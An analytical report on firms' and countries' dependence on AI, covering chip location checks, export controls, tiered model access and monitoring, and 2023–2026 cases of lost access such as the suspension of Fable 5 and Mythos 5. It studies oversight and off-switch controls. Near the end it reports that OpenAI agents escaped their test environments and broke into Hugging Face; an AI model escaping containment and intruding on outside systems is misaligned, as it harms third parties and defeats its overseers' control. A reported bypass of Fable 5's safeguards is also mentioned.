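Written records may not be enough to replace experts. In the 2000s the US government needed more Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. Making the material again cost tens of millions of dollars and helped delay the refurbishment of the warheads.

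A company could have a similar problem with software that AI wrote and no employee has read. Google and Anthropic report that AI writes half or more of their code, but those figures do not show how much people have read or could repair. AI can also document and explain old code that nobody understands. A rival supplier's AI could probably do this too, so the company might need some AI to maintain its software, but not the one that wrote it.

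### Skills that nobody misses

Societies have given up many skills, such as using a slide rule or driving a horse and cart, with little harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the limited evidence of deskilling from AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

Pocket calculators were safe to rely on because many companies made them, they broke one at a time, and no manufacturer could switch them off from a distance. Satellite navigation is less safe to rely on because an enemy might disrupt the signals. Partly for that reason, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars in 2015, after dropping the lessons in the late 1990s.

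In the first section's example, the firm loses nothing by forgetting its skills as long as it can switch to a rival supplier and still earn 90. Lost skills matter if every supplier fails at once or becomes too expensive. Today's leading AI models share chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, so their risk of failing together is closer to that of satellite navigation. An open-weight model on the firm's own computers is more like a calculator, which the firm can keep using if the supplier fails or raises its prices.

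How much skill is worth keeping also depends on how long the work can wait. An advertising agency could probably close for a week during an AI outage, but a hospital needs enough people who can treat emergencies without AI.

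## How monitoring and control systems built for safety could shape dependence

A firm on good terms with its AI supplier can still lose access to AI, because other companies and governments control parts of the supply chain that runs from chip factories to working AI systems. Most of these controls exist to prevent smuggling, cyberattacks and other harms. But a system that can keep AI from a terrorist group can also keep it from a customer, a competitor or a country. Some of the strongest controls are still designs, so nobody knows how well they would work or how the people in charge of them would use them.

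*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, summarises an influential 2024 case for governing AI through compute, made by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to buy or run unnoticed. Officials can count chips and measure their use. They can also withhold chips, which is harder to do with data and algorithms because those are easy to copy. And because very few companies can make the chips, a government only has to regulate those few. Several of the 19 authors work at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues say it is healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

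Compute is only part of the control infrastructure. The table shows who held which controls in December 2026.

| Layer | Who holds the controls | What they reveal | What they can deny | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip companies, export officials | Where chips are and who bought them | New chips, and perhaps later the use of old ones | Some location checks in use, operating licences proposed |
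| Data centres | Cloud companies, export officials | Who rents computing capacity and how much | Rented capacity | In use |
| Models | AI developers | Who the users are and what they ask | A whole model or some of its abilities | In use |
| Agents | Developers, websites, payment companies | Which agent did what, and for whom | Access to accounts, shops and services | Logs in use, common identifiers mostly proposed |
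| Law | Governments and courts | Test results and incident reports | Export or sale of a model or chip | Export and EU powers in force, US licensing of outside auditors proposed |

### Chips

Officials worry that smugglers take advanced chips to countries barred from buying them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular way to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which includes cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If it replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur, it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away.

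Nvidia first planned its location software as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. About a year later, the company said some overseas cloud companies would have to use it. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

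The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require chips to have some way of verifying their location. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. But one of its sponsors, Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

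O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss offline licensing, in which a chip performs certain operations only while it holds a valid digital licence. This would make a country that imports chips much more vulnerable to an export ban. A country that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would lose a fifth of its capacity in the first year of a ban. If its chips also needed 90-day licences and the supplier stopped renewing them, it could lose all its capacity for the licensed operations within three months.

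Secure licensing and metering inside the chip are still years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware controls by readiness and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features. Widespread use would take another four years. If development began in early 2027, the features would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

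### Data centres

To bill customers, cloud companies already record who rents their chips, which chips and for how long. Software can also estimate what a customer is doing from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests where nobody tried to fool it.

Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind of job correctly. It would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. If a cloud company suspended everyone flagged, about half would have done nothing the rule was meant to catch.

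In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to rented computing. Any data centre in the world that uses the controlled chips needs a licence to give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing capacity. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers using rented chips to train or supply models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

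National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule can apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed before the rule existed. Suppliers must also find out who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

Exports of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the transactions are reported monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which gives Malaysian businesses another reason to rent computing power from American companies.

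### Models and agents

AI developers have the finest control over access because they can refuse individual requests. With tiered access, they offer different capabilities of the same model depending on who the user is and how the developer has vetted them. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while a small group of approved testers can use its full abilities. Anthropic also uses tiered access for its Mythos 5 model. Developers restrict access this way because an AI system that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

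An approved security firm can then sell services that its competitors cannot match. If the developer later moved the firm to a lower tier, the firm could lose the customers who buy those services, even though it could still use the model for everything else.

Developers also keep records of what people ask, since misuse may only become apparent over several conversations. OpenAI has normally kept business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These records can contain details of unfinished products, legal advice and negotiating plans.

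An AI agent that books travel or moves money leaves traces with many companies, and it may be unclear who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) therefore discusses real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that let a bank or website know which agent it is dealing with. In 2025 Visa introduced a scheme for identifying shopping agents, but no common system covers agents in general. If shops, banks and public offices all required the same identifier, its issuer could shut a person's agent out of all of them at once.

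### Law

Governments can give orders to the companies at every other layer. In June 2026, for example, a US export order led a developer to suspend two models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

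In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that obligations would depend on what a system can do and would be lightest for companies that only use other companies' AI. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, says the government would license the outside reviewers and could revoke a licence if their work proved unreliable.

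### How controls could deepen dependence

Economists call a good excludable if someone can keep other people from using it. Open-weight models are hardly excludable today, but operating licences for chips would change this. A firm could have a copy of a model on its own computers and still need permission to run it.

Licensing can also unintentionally remove alternatives, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If testing, security and reporting cost every supplier $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent and may leave the market.

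In the first section's example, a firm earns 100 with its current supplier, 90 with a rival and 40 without AI. If a licensing rule drives the rival out, the firm's exit cost rises from 10 to 60, but it stays at 10 if both suppliers can afford the licence.

Privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside technology companies websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Websites then used 15 percent fewer of these companies and tended to keep the largest, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising. AI licensing could have a longer-lasting effect if it required expensive tests for every new model, or a smaller one if it exempted small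 developers.

Controls can also serve purposes that nobody mentioned when they were introduced. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip companies could use them to enforce their own terms of sale. For example, some customers train AI on Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips, against the company's terms. If Nvidia could use controls that governments had wanted for security to block this, those customers would lose the cheaper option.

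Export controls have already become a source of revenue. According to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, an arrangement whose legality is disputed. AI companies' records have also been put to new uses. In 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

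*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how a useful network can become a source of state power. Banks around the world send payment messages through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks founded to make international payments easier. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 an EU ban led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman call the power to gather information from such a hub the "panopticon effect" and the power to cut others off the "chokepoint effect". Only states with legal authority over the hub can use either power.

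The United States has authority over Nvidia, the largest cloud companies and several leading developers, so AI gives it the power both to monitor users and to cut off their access. Prompts could reveal more than payment messages do. But AI models are easier to replace than SWIFT, because a bank needs the network that other banks use, while a firm can use a different model than its customers and suppliers do. The power to cut off access also weakens with use. Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians were discussing whether to cut it off from SWIFT. Advanced chips are a stronger chokepoint than models because they take much longer to replace.

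### How controls could protect people who depend on AI

An economy that relies on AI has more to lose from an AI disaster. After a serious cyberattack, for example, a government might suspend every similar model, including those of suppliers that had done nothing wrong. In the worked example, suspending both suppliers for a year would cost the firm 60. If licensing cut the chance of this from 10 to 2 percent a year, it would save the firm 4.8 a year on average. Licensing would therefore leave the firm better off as long as it raised the yearly bill by less than 4.8 and the rival stayed in the market.

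Controls also give the public some power over suppliers. The supplier in the example loses only 1 if a single customer leaves, but it could lose a large part of its revenue if the European Commission closed a market of about 450 million people. Citizens with little individual bargaining power can therefore bargain strongly through a government that answers to them. For this to work, the government must be able to find out what the supplier's systems do. If an AI agent wrongly stops someone's benefits, the government can use a log to find out whether the error came from the developer, the agency or the data.

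Monitoring could also help governments collect taxes. To enforce a token tax, for example, a government would need to check how much AI a company has sold, and records of chip use could provide a rough test. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the data centre could bring in about $175 million a year. A company that declared only $20 million would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that many chips stood idle or that it used them for its own research. The government could not calculate the tax from chip-hours, because they do not show what the work was worth or where the customers were.

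Countries could also use the controls to check whether others were keeping an agreement. In the earlier example, where two leaders agree to hold back, one who secretly races gains 2 a year until the other notices and loses 2 a year after that. Over ten years, the secret racer gains 2 and then loses 18 if the rival notices after one year, but gains 12 and loses only 8 if the rival takes six years. Early detection makes the agreement worth keeping, unless a short lead would be enough to win permanently. But Ansari finds that the controls a treaty would need most, such as secure meters inside chips, are the furthest from ready.

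An agreement might also share the benefits of AI. Heim and colleagues suggest setting aside compute for universities, start-ups and poorer countries. If a company promised a tenth of its capacity to poorer countries, they could use usage reports to check that they were getting it. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable location checks might reduce the need for export controls on whole countries. Such checks might replace rules like the US licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours, a response to the risk of smuggling. Governments would first have to be very confident in the technology.

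Without controls, power could be just as concentrated. Whoever first built much more capable AI could use it to get further ahead, and others might not find out until it was too late to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to prevent this by sabotaging each other's most ambitious AI projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Such attacks could also cut off hospitals and businesses that used the same data centres. People who depend on AI therefore have an interest in agreements that states can verify, even if they distrust the states that sign them.

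### The off-switch problem

Safety controls protect people least when they need protection most. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the more people's livelihoods depend on AI, the more they would lose by switching it off.

Suppose AI contributes 6 percent of a country's output and nothing can replace it at short notice. Turning it off for a month would cost 0.5 percent of a year's income. If the shutdown would prevent a disaster costing a full year's income, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that disaster is above 0.5 percent. If AI instead contributes 96 percent of output, a month's shutdown would cost 8 percent of a year's income, so a government weighing these costs would tolerate up to an 8 percent chance of disaster before turning the AI off.

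A threat to suspend a company's AI models has little force if the country could not function for a week without them, and the company would know this. Large banks were in a similar position in the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued many of them because their collapse would have damaged the rest of the economy.

But a supplier loses little by cutting off a single customer, however much the economy relies on AI. In the example, the supplier loses 1 and the customer loses 60 if there is no rival. So as dependence grows, controls become less useful for stopping a dangerous system that everyone needs and more useful for pressuring individual people, firms and small countries.

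Governments can reduce this problem by preparing milder options than a complete shutdown. If an older model could do the same work with 5 percent less income, using it for a month would cost 0.4 percent of a year's income, even in the country where AI contributes 96 percent of output. The government could then act on a risk of 1 in 250. The older model would not help if it had the same flaw. A developer might also be able to switch off one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model running. Gomes similarly proposes restricting what chips can do if they fail to report on time, instead of shutting them down.

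These options have to exist before an emergency. Someone has to keep the older model running, and users have to test whether they can manage with it. Companies have little reason to pay for this if they think the government will never use its powers.

### Limiting the people who hold the controls

Heim and colleagues recommend legal safeguards such as public consultation, court review and inspectors inside the regulator. American export controls have few of these, because the law exempts them from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. The export agency invited comments on its November 2026 rule only after the rule had taken effect. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to give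 it the power to control such rentals. It issued the rule without waiting for Congress to pass the bill.

EU law gives developers more protection. A developer can respond to the Commission's findings before being fined, and can challenge the fine in court. But in both systems, a customer who loses access because of an order against its supplier may have no effective way to appeal. A notice period would often help such a customer more than a right to appeal. The November rule gives data centres that already serve the affected companies 90 days to obtain a licence. A firm that needs two months to change suppliers could do so in that time. In an emergency, though, the government might be unable to give notice.

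Another safeguard is to divide control among several parties. Nuclear weapons already have locks that take more than one authorised person to open. Heim and colleagues describe a shared "start switch" that would restrain developers by requiring several parties to approve a very risky training run. Gomes wants several parties to approve any decision to slow chips down or revoke their licences, which would restrain whoever could cut users off.

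If one official can cut users off and has a 10 percent chance of misusing that power, requiring three of five such officials to agree reduces the chance to about 1 percent, provided they decide independently. If all five take orders from the same government, the chance could still be close to 10 percent. Requiring all five to agree would make misuse rarer but could prevent a necessary shutdown. If each had a 20 percent chance of refusing, at least one would block it about two times in three.

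Governments can also limit what information the controls collect, which would leave officials less to use for other purposes. Heim and colleagues propose checking the identity of only those customers who directly buy large amounts of computing capacity, which would hardly affect ordinary people's privacy. Chips could report that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the data or the model. But these checks would miss a criminal who used little computing capacity, so developers would still want to read some prompts.

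Open standards are more useful against commercial lock-in. Gomes warns that if one company owned the technology for verifying chips, everyone else would depend on that company. A public standard would let several companies make compatible equipment. The same idea could apply to tiered access. If developers accepted each other's identity checks, an approved customer could change suppliers without applying again, though this would not help a customer who had no other supplier to move to.

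Buyers may also avoid controlled chips even if nobody ever uses the power to restrict them. Gomes cites Heim's observation that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else could switch off remotely. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether its location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. Sellers of controlled chips therefore have a commercial reason to accept independent inspection and public logs of every decision to restrict a chip.

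### The open-weight paradox

Open-weight models give users a fallback, though they do not restrain the people who hold the controls. If the firm in the example could earn 80 by running an open model on its own computers, losing the rival supplier would raise its exit cost to 20 rather than 60.

The same independence makes these models dangerous, because malicious users can remove their safeguards. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may still make people less safe, because countries that cannot train their own models would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some users would move to suppliers that nobody supervises.

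Gomes's evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that people in their organisations used banned AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. These examples show that some people get around restrictions, but not how many others gave up or whether the restrictions did more harm than good. Neither example concerns a ban on open-weight models. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extremely dangerous capabilities.

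Delaying open models would cost users much less than banning them. If safety tests held back each open model for several months and the firm earned 75 with the older version instead of 80, its exit cost would rise from 20 to 25, compared with 60 under a ban. The delay would make people safer only if software companies and others used the time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. A few months might not be enough for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

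Gomes prefers controls on hardware, which would let developers publish models while authorities monitored how people used them. But he also proposes tying the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copies. A firm that kept such a model as a fallback would depend on whoever approved its machines. The model would protect the firm against the loss of its usual supplier only if the approving authority was independent of that supplier. It would protect against a government order only if that government could not withdraw the approval on its own.

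## Cases: what happened when access to AI was cut off

People have already lost access to AI several times, because of government orders, technical faults and disputes between companies. In two cases, researchers measured how the loss affected users' work. None of these cases resembles losing access in an economy that runs on AI, because people still did most of the work and most users could switch to another model.

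The table compares four cases. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are models from Anthropic, and Cursor is a program for writing code with AI.

| Case | Who decided | Stated ground | Length | Main substitutes | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Privacy | About four weeks | Other AI tools, or a connection through another country | Between nothing and 6.4% of programmers' output, and lower share prices |
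| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | National security | 19 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic's older models | No significant change in finished code |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 3 September 2026 | Nobody | Technical faults | Up to about three hours | Suppliers that were still working | Not measured |
| OpenAI models in Cursor, announced August 2026 | OpenAI | Doubts that Cursor's new owner would keep to the contract | Permanent, after 76 days' notice | Other models, or the user's own OpenAI account | Not measured |

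### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, for defending computer systems.

Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to any foreign national, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the letter. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The order therefore covered access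 by a Canadian engineer in Boston, for example, and even by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers got no notice. Anthropic's other models, the strongest of which was Opus 4.8, kept running.

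Anthropic could have kept its American customers online with better identity checks. But such checks would make it easier for the government to issue similar orders in future, since only foreigners would lose access.

After researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, officials worried that people could use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said that this order did not meet that standard and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

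### The government's case

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security pointed out at the time, so its case must be reconstructed from letters that reached the press, congressional testimony and remarks by unnamed officials.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

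Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control agency, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and denied that it was based on a phone call, as press reports about Amazon's chief executive had suggested (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

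Other officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that Anthropic had refused an earlier request to pause the release, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls said that the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said that officials had at first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving any details.

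Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing the models. According to Anthropic, researchers at the centre later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original risk was probably small, though even strong safeguards can have one dangerous gap. Outsiders cannot judge the risk without seeing the government's assessment.

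The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that three of the department's published opinions had said remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. But the government lifted the order in under three weeks, and few lawsuits are decided that quickly.

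### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government held talks throughout the suspension. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that they had made "significant progress" and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos 5 for the same purpose had to wait for access.

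On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned the next day.

When the model returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users who found the model more restricted. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and compute for joint research. Its customers had no part in these negotiations, although the result changed what they could do with the model.

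The order probably influenced other developers too. Under a separate executive order from early June, developers can voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has other tools if they do not take part. On 26 June, OpenAI released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Once a government has used a power, developers may therefore comply with its later requests without being ordered to.

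### What the suspension cost programmers

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement. It uses public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it. Accepted changes become part of the project, so the share of proposed changes accepted within seven days is a rough measure of finished work.

Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. While Fable 5 was available, 82 percent of the first group's proposals that named a Claude model named Fable 5. During the suspension, that share fell to under 1 percent, and about three quarters named Opus 4.8.

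Access to Fable 5 raised the share of accepted changes by an estimated 1.4 percentage points compared with the suspension, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from -1.4 to 4.3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The programmers also proposed changes at about the same rate, 5.0 a day during the suspension and 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. Hua found no improvement after five ordinary model upgrades either, and suspects that programmers mostly give AI tasks that older models can already do.

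The acceptance rate could miss a real loss. The programmers already had about 93 percent of their changes accepted before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of the proposals, programmers had approved their own changes in 95 percent of the accepted cases, so acceptance shows that a programmer was satisfied but not that the code was good. The rate also would not show whether someone needed an extra hour to finish a change with Opus 4.8.

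The result is a better measure of what the newest model adds than of what AI as a whole adds. In the first section's example, a firm earns 100 a year with its AI supplier and 40 without AI. If an older model from the same supplier would let it earn 99, losing the newest one for 19 days would cost it about 0.05. Losing all AI for that long would cost about 3.1, or 60 times as much.

Three days is also too short for a firm to redesign its work around a model or for its staff to lose skills. After Fable 5 returned, the programmers named it in only 27 percent of their proposals. The new filter and usage limits may have discouraged some, but most clearly had an acceptable alternative.

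The loss may have been greater in work that Hua did not study. Security experts led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter, which Steptoe describes, that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. A defender needs to find a flaw before an attacker does, so having a slightly weaker model could be much more harmful in this work than in ordinary programming. NDTV quotes Indian executives who called the shutdown an operational shock but gave no figures for lost work or income.

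The case is therefore strong evidence that a government can cut off users around the world from a model within hours, but we can learn little from it about how much those users depended on AI.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy had already imposed a broader cutoff in 2023. At the start of April, its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then about four months old, because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

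*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which covered about 8,000 GitHub users, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days after they lost access to ChatGPT, then recovered. The version that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reports very different results. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to do any productive work on a given day, at least for the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

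Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days before the ban with four after it. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4 percent and led programmers to take up fewer new programming languages. In this study, beginners' output benefited most from having ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

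The longer study is a better guide to the effects of a lasting loss of access, since a programmer may take weeks to finish a project. But neither study shows what happens without any AI. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. They could also make their connection appear to come from another country, so some in the Italian group may never have stopped using ChatGPT.

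Investors seem to have expected much more harm. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports research by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues on Italian firms in industries that adopted such AI early. During the ban, these firms' shares returned 8.7 percent less than similar European shares. Disruption in that month alone cannot explain the gap, because even a firm that lost its entire profit for the month would lose only about a twelfth of one year's profit, and its share price reflects the profits of many years. Investors may have feared a long ban or stricter rules afterwards, or something else may have lowered Italian share prices at the same time.

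### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI suppliers had faults at the same time. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the times in US Pacific time. Anthropic reported errors in several of its models at 6:23 and a fix at 9:16. OpenAI said a "routing error" began at about 7:43, and it marked the problem as solved at 9:15. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, reported a fix at 10:05.

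A firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as a backup would have had a working backup for about 80 minutes. For the next hour and a half, both services had faults. Some requests probably still went through, since the companies reported "elevated errors" and not a complete shutdown.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, said a failure at its Memphis data centre had disrupted Grok, and apologised to other companies that use its computing capacity. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, so the same failure could have affected Claude. But Anthropic also runs its models in many other places, and neither company confirmed a link. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failures that day.

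OpenAI's fault is harder to connect with Memphis. Some people suggested that Claude and Grok users had all moved to ChatGPT at once and overloaded it. OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour after Anthropic's, which is consistent with that explanation. But the routing error could also have been a coincidence, and OpenAI did not say what caused it.

Even if that explanation is wrong for this outage, backup suppliers may run out of capacity when many customers turn to them at once. By the late-2025 estimates given earlier, Anthropic had 40 percent of the market for models sold to businesses and OpenAI had 27 percent. If all of Anthropic's business customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would suddenly have to serve about two and a half times its usual business demand. Switching is therefore harder when all of a supplier's customers have to leave together than when one firm leaves alone.

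### When a supplier decides

Companies can also withdraw access for their own reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. OpenAI also refused to supply any new models in the meantime.

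OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw its models, since its coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor.

Cursor seemed able to do without OpenAI's models with little disruption. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that they handled about 5 percent of its traffic, and that he was trying to settle the dispute. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* reports that within hours Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic may have wanted the business, but it also has reason to stay on good terms with Cursor's owner, SpaceX, from which it rents computing capacity.

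Some individual users had more to lose. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, they could connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor, but it would not work with features such as autocomplete or background agents. They could also install Codex inside Cursor or choose another model. The 76 days' notice gave them time to try each option before they needed it, while Fable 5's customers had a weekend to find a replacement.

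A developer can also hold back a model before anyone relies on it. Engadget reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI had slowed work on Astra, its upcoming model, because its AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not yet available to the public, so customers lost nothing they were already using.

### How customers and governments responded

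After the June order, lawyers and technology executives gave customers similar advice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told firms to find every program that used the models, including those that switched to the latest version automatically. Executives quoted by NDTV recommended having several suppliers, using software that can switch between them, and asking for protection in contracts. A contract may bring compensation, but it cannot oblige a supplier to ignore a government order.

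This advice does not show how many firms followed it, and many may have decided not to if they expected only short interruptions. Suppose a ready backup costs the firm in the example 1 a year. A 19-day interruption would cost the firm about 0.5 if it switched at once to a rival provider, and 3.1 if it had to work without AI. The backup would save 2.6 each time, so it pays for itself only if such interruptions happen more than about once every two and a half years. In a year-long interruption it would save 50, which would make it worth having even if the firm expected one only every 40 years.

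The order on Fable 5 named only Anthropic's models, so a second American supplier would have helped. If an order covered every advanced American model, a firm outside the United States would instead need a model on its own computers or a supplier not subject to US orders.

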